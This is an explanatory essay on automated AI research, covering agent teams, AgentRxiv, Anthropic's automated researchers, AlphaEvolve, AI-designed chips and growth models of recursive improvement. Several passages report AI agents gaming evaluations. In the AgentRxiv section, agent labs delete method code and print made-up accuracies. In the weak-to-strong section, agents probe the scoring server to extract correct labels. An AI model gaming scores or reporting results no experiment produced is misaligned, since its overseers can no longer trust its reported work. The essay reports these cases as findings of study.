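GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with no special prompting. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, and its best technique raised the score to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor took away access to AgentRxiv, the best score was 73.8%, or 22 fewer problems out of 500, with little improvement after the first ten papers. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4%, so the higher score was not due to one lucky run.

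However, the laboratory in this test was reading its own earlier papers. Without AgentRxiv it started from scratch every time, so the test mainly shows the value of keeping a record. To see what a laboratory gains from other laboratories, Schmidgall and Moor ran three at once, each able to read the papers the other two uploaded.

| | One laboratory | Three sharing laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
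| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Average of three laboratories' best scores | 77.4% (three separate runs) | 78.7% |
| Papers written before reaching 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Running time | 50.6 hours | 42.4 to 64.0 hours each |
| Total cost | $92 | $280 |

The averages are the fairest comparison, because each laboratory wrote 40 papers whether it worked alone or shared findings with others. The average was 1.3 points higher with sharing, a difference of six or seven problems. With three runs on each side, that difference could easily be luck.

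The difference in speed is larger, but it also needs careful interpretation. Schmidgall and Moor seem to count papers per laboratory, since their chart stops at 40 papers although the three laboratories wrote 120. If so, the three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers each, or 21 in total, nearly as many as the 23 that one laboratory needed. On that count, they did about the same amount of work in about a third of the time. They then wrote another 99 papers and gained 3.6 points.

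The best technique from the single laboratory, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has a model reason along several paths and combines the answers according to how confident it is in each. It raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other benchmarks by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Across five models, most of them stronger than GPT-4o mini, it raised the average score on MATH-500 by only one point and slightly lowered the average on a set of graduate-level science questions. Schmidgall and Moor concede that the technique is close to existing methods and the laboratories' better discoveries were mostly variations on known algorithms.

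Some of the papers also reported results that no experiment had produced. When a laboratory's code failed, its repair tool sometimes deleted the core of the method, and some programs printed realistic accuracies that came from random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the writing stage encouraged this, because a language model scored the drafts and probably gave higher scores to those with better results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. Without that check, laboratories could keep refining a technique that never worked over many papers.

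### Nine automated researchers at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a larger experiment with much stronger agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Anthropic explains that the weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

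The agents tried to maximise the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of a strong model trained with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student model had four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

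Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code to a common store. A separate server held the correct labels and returned a score for each set of predictions. The researchers gave the agents no fixed workflow, because in earlier trials one had made them commit to full experiments before doing a quick check of the underlying idea.

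Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The result is impressive, but the comparison favors the agents. They had more working time, since two people have at most 336 hours between them in seven days, and they were free to invent new methods while the researchers were adjusting existing ones.

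The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to change a single prediction and resubmit to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Another was to train models from many random starting points, keep whichever scored best, and use it to train the next one. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these hacks. They found that limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

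They therefore tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and computer code. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse on code. The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had asked the model for its preferences too crudely. The Decoder reported that the results had "vanished in production", although this test did not use the best method.

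Methods transferred better in Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, one kind at a time. The best methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They could also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. But the agents could run experiments and revise their ideas, while the people could not, so some of the agents' advantage may come from feedback rather than better ideas.

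Neither result shows how much the agents gained from one another. Wen and colleagues did not run nine agents without a forum, so sharing may have contributed a lot or very little to the 0.97.

During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings. Agents could search a database by keyword, ask a search tool, or have every finding copied into their own sandbox. Copying everything worked best. Agents wrote little more than keywords even when they used the search tool, but with all the files in their sandbox they came across useful findings they would not have known to look for. Wen and colleagues did not test this at full scale, so the comparison is only suggestive. AgentRxiv's search may have the same weakness, since it returns the papers that most resemble the query.

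### When copies have the same ideas

The April experiment tested one cause of wasted effort. In one group, each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions. The group with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as data filtering or self-training, and then measured how evenly the agents were spread. The measure is Shannon entropy,

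H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six of them move to self-training and the other three to data filtering, it falls to 0.92. Agents without assigned directions quickly crowded into a few families, self-training above all, while those with assigned directions stayed spread out.

Agents that share a base model tend to have the same first idea. Seeing one another's results can narrow their search further, as it did for the agents that chose among 25 options. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than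 human ones, though today AI teams are much less varied.

When agents don't know what the others are testing, they can waste many tests on duplicates. Suppose each agent independently picks one of 100 promising ideas at random. Ten agents will test 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred will test 63, and a thousand will test practically all of them. Going from a hundred agents to a thousand therefore adds 900 tests but covers only about 37 more ideas.

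If the agents keep a shared list and cross off each idea when one of them takes it, 100 agents can test all 100 ideas with almost no duplication. Sharing can't help the other 900 agents, which have nothing to test until someone thinks of a new idea.

### Output as a power of the number of agents

Economists often summarise these losses with the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, which measures how well the work divides. If N agents together produce N^λ times the output of one agent, there is no loss when λ = 1, and the extra agents add nothing when λ = 0.

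| λ | Output of 10 agents | Output of 1,000 agents | Agents needed to double one agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 32 |

Small differences in λ have a large effect when there are many agents. With a thousand agents, λ = 0.7 gives four times the output of λ = 0.5. The philosopher Toby Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. Ord notes that economists' estimates for human teams are about the same.

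λ may not stay the same as a team grows, because some steps have to wait for others, such as a second experiment that depends on the result of the first. Amdahl's law describes the effect. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can make the work ten times as fast.

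Trammell makes the same point about research as a whole. Doubling the number of workers and machines can at least double the output of goods, because the additions can repeat what the existing ones do, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new discovery. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, install and test the changes, probably over several rounds.

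In Trammell's model, the effective research input is the smaller of two quantities: the labour and computation available, and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Better tools, such as a forum or a shared code store, raise that second limit. Trammell thinks automation could raise it a long way in one jump, since new copies of an agent don't need years of education and can read each other's experiment logs directly. After that, the number of agents could still grow faster than the ability to use them.

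### Solving problems sooner and solving harder ones

A team of agents can be valuable even if one agent could solve everything the team solves. In October 2026, OpenAI and its partners set thousands of agents to work on data from millions of mouse brain cells. Each agent studied the effects of disrupting one gene. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* that they finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that manual review would take months to a year.

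At the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 scientific references, while the thousands of agents together cited more than 700. In a blind comparison, human experts preferred the group's reports 75% of the time. This task suits a large team unusually well because an agent studying one gene hardly needs to wait for an agent studying another, so λ should be close to 1 until no genes are left to study. Biologists still have to test the findings, so the experiment is better evidence of wide coverage than of discovery.

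It is harder to say what a team adds on one difficult problem. Suppose that a single attempt has a probability p of succeeding. The probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one agent has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, a thousand agents working independently have a 63% chance that at least one of them solves it. The team then appears to have solved a problem that was out of reach for one agent, although one agent could have solved it with enough attempts. If the chance is zero because the solution needs an idea that the model never has, adding agents doesn't help. Agents that share partial results can sometimes escape this limit, since one may supply a step that the others would never find. Experiments on large teams mainly need to establish how often this happens.

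The evidence on how much each extra agent adds is mixed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100 agents, and Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from the first ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This is what one would expect if extra agents mostly make the work faster.

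In September 2026, however, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, according to Understanding AI. A team also finished one task that the single agent could not. Teams had the greatest advantage on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Much AI research fits that description, although the study covered only a few examples.

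Adding agents can also make a group worse. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents identify a national flag when each could see only part of it. Groups did best with 16 agents, according to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?") in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. It reports that smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The game required 85% of the agents to agree for three rounds in a row, so division hurt a group much more than it would in a research project. A group searching for a better training method can succeed even if only one camp is right, as long as somebody tests the results.

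### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest team of agents to work on a single problem is one that OpenAI announced in September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

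Press accounts generally describe the problem as solved. However, the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been published and has stood for at least two years, and OpenAI's proof is a few weeks old.

Even if the proof is correct, it is little evidence of how much the 10,000th agent helped. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said in an interview that he had no evidence that the problem needed so many. A thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but such runs are so expensive that OpenAI had not tested this. He gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents, and said the main reason for the success was a very powerful new model.

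The work took a century of agent time, so one agent working alone would have needed a hundred years. Dividing such a problem among a team can make it solvable in practice, even if the team is no cleverer than its members. Understanding AI adds that in AI research, speed can also lead to greater ability. Agents that run more experiments in a month do not get smarter that month, but their experiments might make the next model smarter. Brown thought AI research could become three times faster, but did not expect it to become a hundred times faster any time soon.

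### The argument that gains flatten quickly

In an October 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that people expect far too much from large numbers of agents. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam thinks that even a power law with a low λ may be too optimistic. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of agents raises output by the same percentage. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, so a team that scores 50 points with one agent and 55 with ten would need 1,000 to reach 65. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before. Naam thinks the best available evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse, and he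 doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

His earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached a similar view of AI research as a whole. He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments depended only on tokens, λ would be about 0.1.

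But it surely depends on other things. Experiments in AI research need processors to train and test models, and the number of processors didn't grow 124-fold. The agents presumably used many of the tokens to write code, check results and do other work that doesn't increase the number of experiments. The figure is good evidence that a huge increase in AI activity can leave a more useful quantity almost unchanged, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if processors and agents increased together.

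Test scores can also make returns look worse than they are. A score cannot go above 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually even if the team keeps improving. Going from 90% to 95% adds the same number of points as going from 50% to 55%, but it halves the failures and probably means solving much harder tasks. A flat benchmark curve therefore does not necessarily mean a low λ for research.

Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and too few, and that better ways of dividing up a problem could change the results. He mainly doubts that teams of agents can produce new concepts, which he expects self-improvement to need. Neither a Navier–Stokes proof from a new model nor a set of better prompts from AgentRxiv settles whether they can.

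### The assumption that doubling labour more than doubles progress

The forecasts Naam criticises assume much higher returns. He says that an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers (λ = 1). By his account, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that doubling effective research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, if the software starts from the same level.

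In the notation used here, that is λ = 1.38, which gives strange results for large increases in headcount. A thousand times as many agents would improve software nearly 14,000 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than 40 minutes. No experiment on teams of agents has come close to a speedup this large, and Trammell's robot factory is a good reason to think that nothing could. Chan and colleagues do not predict it either. They estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that returns hold up and nothing else slows it.

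They also list duplicated effort as a form of diminishing returns, along with the difficulty of splitting up the most valuable research. Their case for acceleration depends more on successive generations of AI. Each generation does more of the research, and does it better and faster, so the workforce grows in quality and speed as well as in numbers. They calculate that one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while the company now employs thousands. Conversely, they suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

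This is a fair reply to part of Naam's argument. A researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anybody's work, and a researcher with better judgement avoids experiments that a thousand weaker ones would have run. Doubling "effective labour" by making researchers faster or better could therefore achieve more than doubling the number of identical agents. But for the same reason, we shouldn't use a return measured on better researchers to predict the effect of more copies.

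The historical evidence that Chan and colleagues cite bears on λ only indirectly. They rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the "returns to research effort" between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which sets out Eth and Davidson's case, likewise finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Both results compare the gain from more research with the rate at which new improvements get harder to find. This ratio can be above 1 even when λ is well below 1, if improvements get harder to find slowly enough. The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that progress could accelerate, but doesn't by itself support a λ of 1.38.

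The historical estimates also come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually, whereas Chan and colleagues are considering a thousandfold increase. At λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in equally good researchers would still speed up research by a factor of 32. At λ = 0.2, it would speed up research by a factor of four, close to the threefold improvement that Brown would not rule out.

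Trammell proposes measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as reducing the computation needed to train a small language model, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same software and stop at the same time, researchers could tell the losses from working in parallel apart from the growing difficulty of later improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools let more agents contribute. Running each group again with the forum switched off would also be useful, since neither AgentRxiv nor Anthropic's experiments included a large team with the same computation but no way to share.

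## Shared designs for hardware

The agents in these experiments ran on chips and low-level software that people had developed. AI systems now help improve both, so one model can find a change that makes the next model cheaper to train. How fast this can repeat depends heavily on whether the change is to software or hardware.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that looks for better programs by editing existing ones and testing the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person first supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

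1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as examples.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for one of Google's Gemini models.
3. The model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text that should replace it.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, which can then serve as a parent or an example.

The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones. A search needs thousands of proposals, and fully evaluating one program can take 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can begin with easy tests and drop any program that fails them.

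The database does the same job as DGM's archive, but a new program can draw on several earlier programs instead of one parent. The rule for choosing programs uses ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best design of each type, and from island models, in which separate populations occasionally exchange members. Islands are partially connected, an arrangement that helped Derex and Boyd's groups.

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of the database on two mathematical problems by comparing the full system with a version that showed the models the same starting program every time. With the same amount of computing, the full system did clearly better over three runs. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show how much the exchange between lineages contributes, because they didn't test removing the exchange alone.

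### Four changes to Google's computing

The first change was to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if most of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each available machine a score,

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the processor capacity that the job needs divided by the machine's free capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and its score is −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free, so m is 0.1 and its score is −5.8. The rule prefers A, where the job takes an equal share of both resources. On B, the job would leave 72 gigabytes of memory with only two cores to use it.

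The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The rule also beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google installed it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had already been in use for more than a year.

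The second change was to a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve improved the rule that divides each matrix into smaller blocks. It timed candidate rules on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips. The search used half of the matrix sizes, and the rest were kept for testing the result. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the original training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

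AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel by 32% for one important model that runs on graphics processors. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input.

The fourth change was to a TPU circuit. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits, and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change and put it into an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues report that design software used at a later stage also found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

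### How the gains return to AlphaEvolve

All of these changes can help AlphaEvolve itself, some less directly than others, because it runs on Google's computers and uses Gemini to propose edits.

| Change | What has to happen first | How AlphaEvolve gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | Google installs the code | More computation is available for searches and for training Gemini |
| Training kernel | Google trains another Gemini model | The same budget buys slightly more training, and the new model proposes the edits |
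| TPU circuit | Google finishes the chip, has it made and installs it | Later models can be cheaper to train and run |

One search found the scheduling rule, and every data centre could use it. A new circuit, however, does not improve the TPUs that Google already owns.

The gains so far are small. If Gemini's training gets its proportional share of the recovered computing capacity, the scheduling rule and the kernel together allow about 1.7% more training on the same machines. AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but 1.7% more training is unlikely to make a model much stronger. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They suggest that training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds could help the next version more, but they had not tried it.

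This is a slight form of recursive improvement. To show that the loop was speeding up, Google would have to measure whether each new version finds more than the last on the same problems with the same amount of computation.

### Results from 2026

A year later, Google was regularly using the system to help design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said that it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it directly into those chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what a cache should discard, in two days instead of months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the extra data written for each request by 20%.

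These are a company's claims about its own product, and they are much less detailed than the 2025 paper. The announcement includes no figure for the power or chip area the new circuit saves, so it is hard to tell whether this was a bigger improvement than removing a few spare bits.

The comparison between two days and several months may also leave out human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. The difference probably depends on how easy the evaluator is to write. A mathematical construction often has an obvious score, while a good engineering solution may have to meet requirements that nobody has written down.

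People still set up the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on a way of computing on encrypted data, describes a programmer supplying the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator.

Other developers have also copied the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. On six of nine problems, it also beat two other open systems, including OpenEvolve, which revised skill files for Jha and colleagues' agents. A description of the method was enough to copy it, so Google did not have to release its code.

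### Chips designed by AI

To design a chip, engineers first decide what it should do, then write code that describes its logic and check that code. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates, places the gates, and connects them with wires. After final checks, the engineers send the layout to a factory.

AlphaChip, an earlier Google system, decides where to place components on a chip. It learns by trial and error from a score for each layout and improves as it works on more chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it handled more of the layout in each new TPU generation up to the sixth, and that its layouts had shorter wires than those by Google's engineers. The comparison is Google's own, but the company did make and use chips with these layouts.

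Other systems have attempted to design entire processors, though much simpler ones. In 2023, researchers in China had an AI system design a processor in about five hours, compared with an estimated 5,000 for a human team. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* rated the processor's performance as equal to that of the Intel i486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

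Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave a more recent agent a 219-word list of requirements. In 12 hours, without human help, it produced several versions of a complete processor, with layouts ready to send to a factory. Krishna and colleagues compare the processor's performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. This is a large advance on the 2023 result, but nobody has yet made the chip, so its speed of 1.48 gigahertz is a prediction.

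Ricursive Intelligence has the most ambitious plans. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip, launched the company in December 2025. Its launch statement described a loop in which AI models design chips that are then used to train better models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Within two months, the company announced that investors had valued it at $4 billion (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). It then had no chip on the market and no public benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*.

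It has since released Ripple-65B, a language model whose 65 billion weights anyone can copy. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* ("Google's former chip architects have developed an AI that can design chips from scratch") reports that Ripple-65B is a general-purpose version of the model in the company's design platform. The company says the model scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a record for an open American model, but the benchmark tests command-line tasks, so the score is weak evidence of its ability to design chips.

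The main promise is speed. Goldie has talked about designing a chip in a week instead of six months to two years, as Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. ETN's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* ("AI to speed up chip design") adds that the platform takes over only after engineers have finished the specification, the logic code and its verification. A week would therefore cover only the later stages of design. The founders also say that the platform optimises a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into dozens of blocks. They have promised to give more details of the layouts later.

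### RepRap, a printer that prints printer parts

Chips are an extreme case of hardware that is hard to copy, because few companies can make advanced ones. RepRap, a project led by Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath, tried to make hardware that people could copy at home. Its 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, and the plans are free. Somebody still has to supply the first set of parts. A commercial 3D printer made them for Darwin, the first RepRap design.

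Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRap machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from a single printer, the population doubled about every two and a half months. Unlike living things that multiply this fast, the machines depended on people at almost every step of the copying. AlphaEvolve's 2025 circuit also needed people, but mostly for different tasks.

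| Step | RepRap | AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the design | People | AlphaEvolve, starting from engineers' code |
| Test the change | People build and use the printer | Verification software and TPU designers |
| Make the parts | The printer makes many of the plastic ones | A chip factory |
| Supply everything else | People buy the motors, electronics and metal parts | People and companies |
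| Assemble the machine | People | Factories and people |

RepRap 3D printers could print some of the parts needed to build another printer, but people made the improvements to the design. AlphaEvolve automated some of the work of improving hardware designs, and factories still manufactured the hardware.

It is hard to say how much of itself a RepRap can make. According to the RepRap website, the share is 70%, and future versions will print their own circuitry but not their chips. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a doctoral thesis from Bath, discusses a future share of 94%. But according to the thesis, RepRaps would be unable to make some parts for a long time, including the heating element, some electronics and the motors, without which they can't print. Like von Neumann's constructor, a RepRap needs a supply of ready-made parts. The thesis describes people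 providing power, computing, raw material and assembly in exchange for what the machine can make.

RepRap's free designs kept spreading, and they turned out to matter more than the printer's ability to copy itself. In Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), a critic who admired the project's community wrote that only a tiny fraction of RepRap owners print other printers. Factories can make printers based on the same designs for much less, because they buy parts in bulk and make many printers at once.

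### Why cycle time limits the pace

If each cycle of improvement multiplies performance by 1 + g and takes T years, performance after one year is

(1 + g)^(1/T)

times what it was at the start. A small gain that arrives often can therefore beat a much larger one that takes years.

| Time between 1% gains | Performance after one year |
|---|---|
| One day | 37.8 times |
| One week | 1.68 times |
| One month | 1.13 times |
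| Two years | 1.005 times |

A chip that took two years to develop would have to be about 1,400 times better than the last one to match an improvement of 1% a day. Chips don't improve by that much, but software hasn't been shown to improve by 1% every day for a year either. The 38-fold figure, like the earlier example of ten machines, assumes that good ideas never run out.

Chips partly make up for long cycles with larger steps. Google's TPU 8t, which it announced in 2026, comes in groups of 9,600 that deliver 121 exaflops, compared with up to 42.5 for groups of the previous chip a year earlier, according to Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The new figure is nearly three times the old one, about what software would achieve by improving 1% every week for two years. (Peak figures can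 exaggerate such gains if the new chip uses less precise arithmetic.)

A company can also release a new chip before it has applied what it learned from the last one. InformatiqueNews' *Google Cloud NEXT'26* reports that, according to Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, the TPU 8 chips had been in development for two years. Yet Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted four new TPU systems in one year. This is possible because teams work on several chips at once. If a company starts a new chip every January and each takes two years, it can release one every year, but what it learns from its 2026 chip can shape only a design that it starts then, which arrives in 2028. Vahdat said that AI agents were not a central topic when work on the TPU 8 chips began, so the designers had to guess what software would need two years later.

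For the same reason, faster design speeds up the whole cycle less than one might expect. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and six to manufacture and test. Cutting design to one week would make that stage 78 times as fast, but the full cycle would only drop from two years to just over six months, making it less than four times as fast. Goldie makes a different argument for quick design, which is that companies could afford custom chips for many more uses, such as spacecraft and augmented reality. That benefit doesn't require the whole cycle to be fast.

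*Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) describes a reported plan to build Gemini into a chip by 2028, with up to ten times the efficiency. If the chip fixes the model's weights, installing a better model will require making another chip, so the chip could not receive shared improvements as quickly as systems that can copy new weights overnight. The efficiency might justify this for a model that Google expects to use unchanged for years.

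### What simulation can shorten

Simulation shortens a design cycle when a computer can predict how the design will behave. It let AlphaEvolve try scheduling rules without disrupting real jobs, and chip designers use it to check logic, timing and power before they build anything. Programmers can also write software for a simulated chip and have it ready when the real one arrives.

Some checks take a long time even on a computer. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs every second would take about 10²² years. Designers therefore prove mathematically that a modified circuit always gives the same answers as the original. AI could make these proofs quicker to produce, so verification may get much faster without any change to manufacturing.

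A simulation is also only as accurate as its model of the real system. Google had detailed records of its data centres, and measurements after the change confirmed the simulator's predictions. For the training kernel, AlphaEvolve used running times on real TPUs, which was easy because the chips already existed. Nobody can time a kernel on a chip that hasn't been built, so developers writing early software for a new chip have to rely on estimates.

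Simulation can't shorten manufacturing, which usually takes months for an advanced chip. It also can't replace all the tests on the finished chip, which may have manufacturing defects or overheat in ways the model missed. If engineers find a serious fault at this stage, they may have to change the layout and wait for another batch. Better simulation makes this less likely, so it can reduce the number of manufacturing rounds.

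Shortening the rounds themselves means improving the factory, and AI may help with that too. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. Lithography is the process that prints circuits onto wafers, and faster simulations let engineers study more ways of doing it. They still have to build the equipment and run wafers through it to find out which ones work. AlphaEvolve can't do this physical testing because it needs an automated evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

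## When mutual improvement accelerates

The table of cycle times is based on the same 1% gain in every cycle. In practice, gains could shrink as researchers use up the easy ideas, or grow as better machines find new ideas faster. Economists have a standard way to work out which effect is stronger.

### Building on existing technology

The economist Charles Jones published the usual model in 1995. Two things determine how much new technology researchers produce in a year: the amount of research labour, L, and the technology they already have, A. The formula is

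Ȧ = L^λ × A^ε,

where Ȧ is the technology added per year and λ, as before, measures how well the work divides. The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. If ε is 0.5, 1% more technology lets the same researchers add about 0.5% more each year.

Better technology gives researchers better tools, which raises ε. But it also means that they have already made the easiest improvements, which lowers it. Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate:

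Ȧ/A = L^λ × A^(ε − 1).

Suppose that L stays fixed and technology starts out growing by 10% a year. What happens next depends on ε:

| ε | Growth rate each time technology doubles | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 0.3% a year |
| 0.9 | Falls by 7% | 5% a year |
| 1 | Stays the same | 10% a year |
| 1.1 | Rises by 7% | 20% a year |

Below one, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, the growth rate keeps rising without anyone adding researchers or computers.

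Self-sustaining acceleration can still be slow. If ε is 1.1 and technology starts out growing by 10% a year, the growth rate takes 50 years to double. If technology starts out tripling every year, the growth rate takes about four and a half years to double. In the equation, technology becomes infinite after 100 years in the first case and about nine in the second. Economists call this a singularity, though a limit the equation leaves out, such as the supply of energy, would stop growth first.

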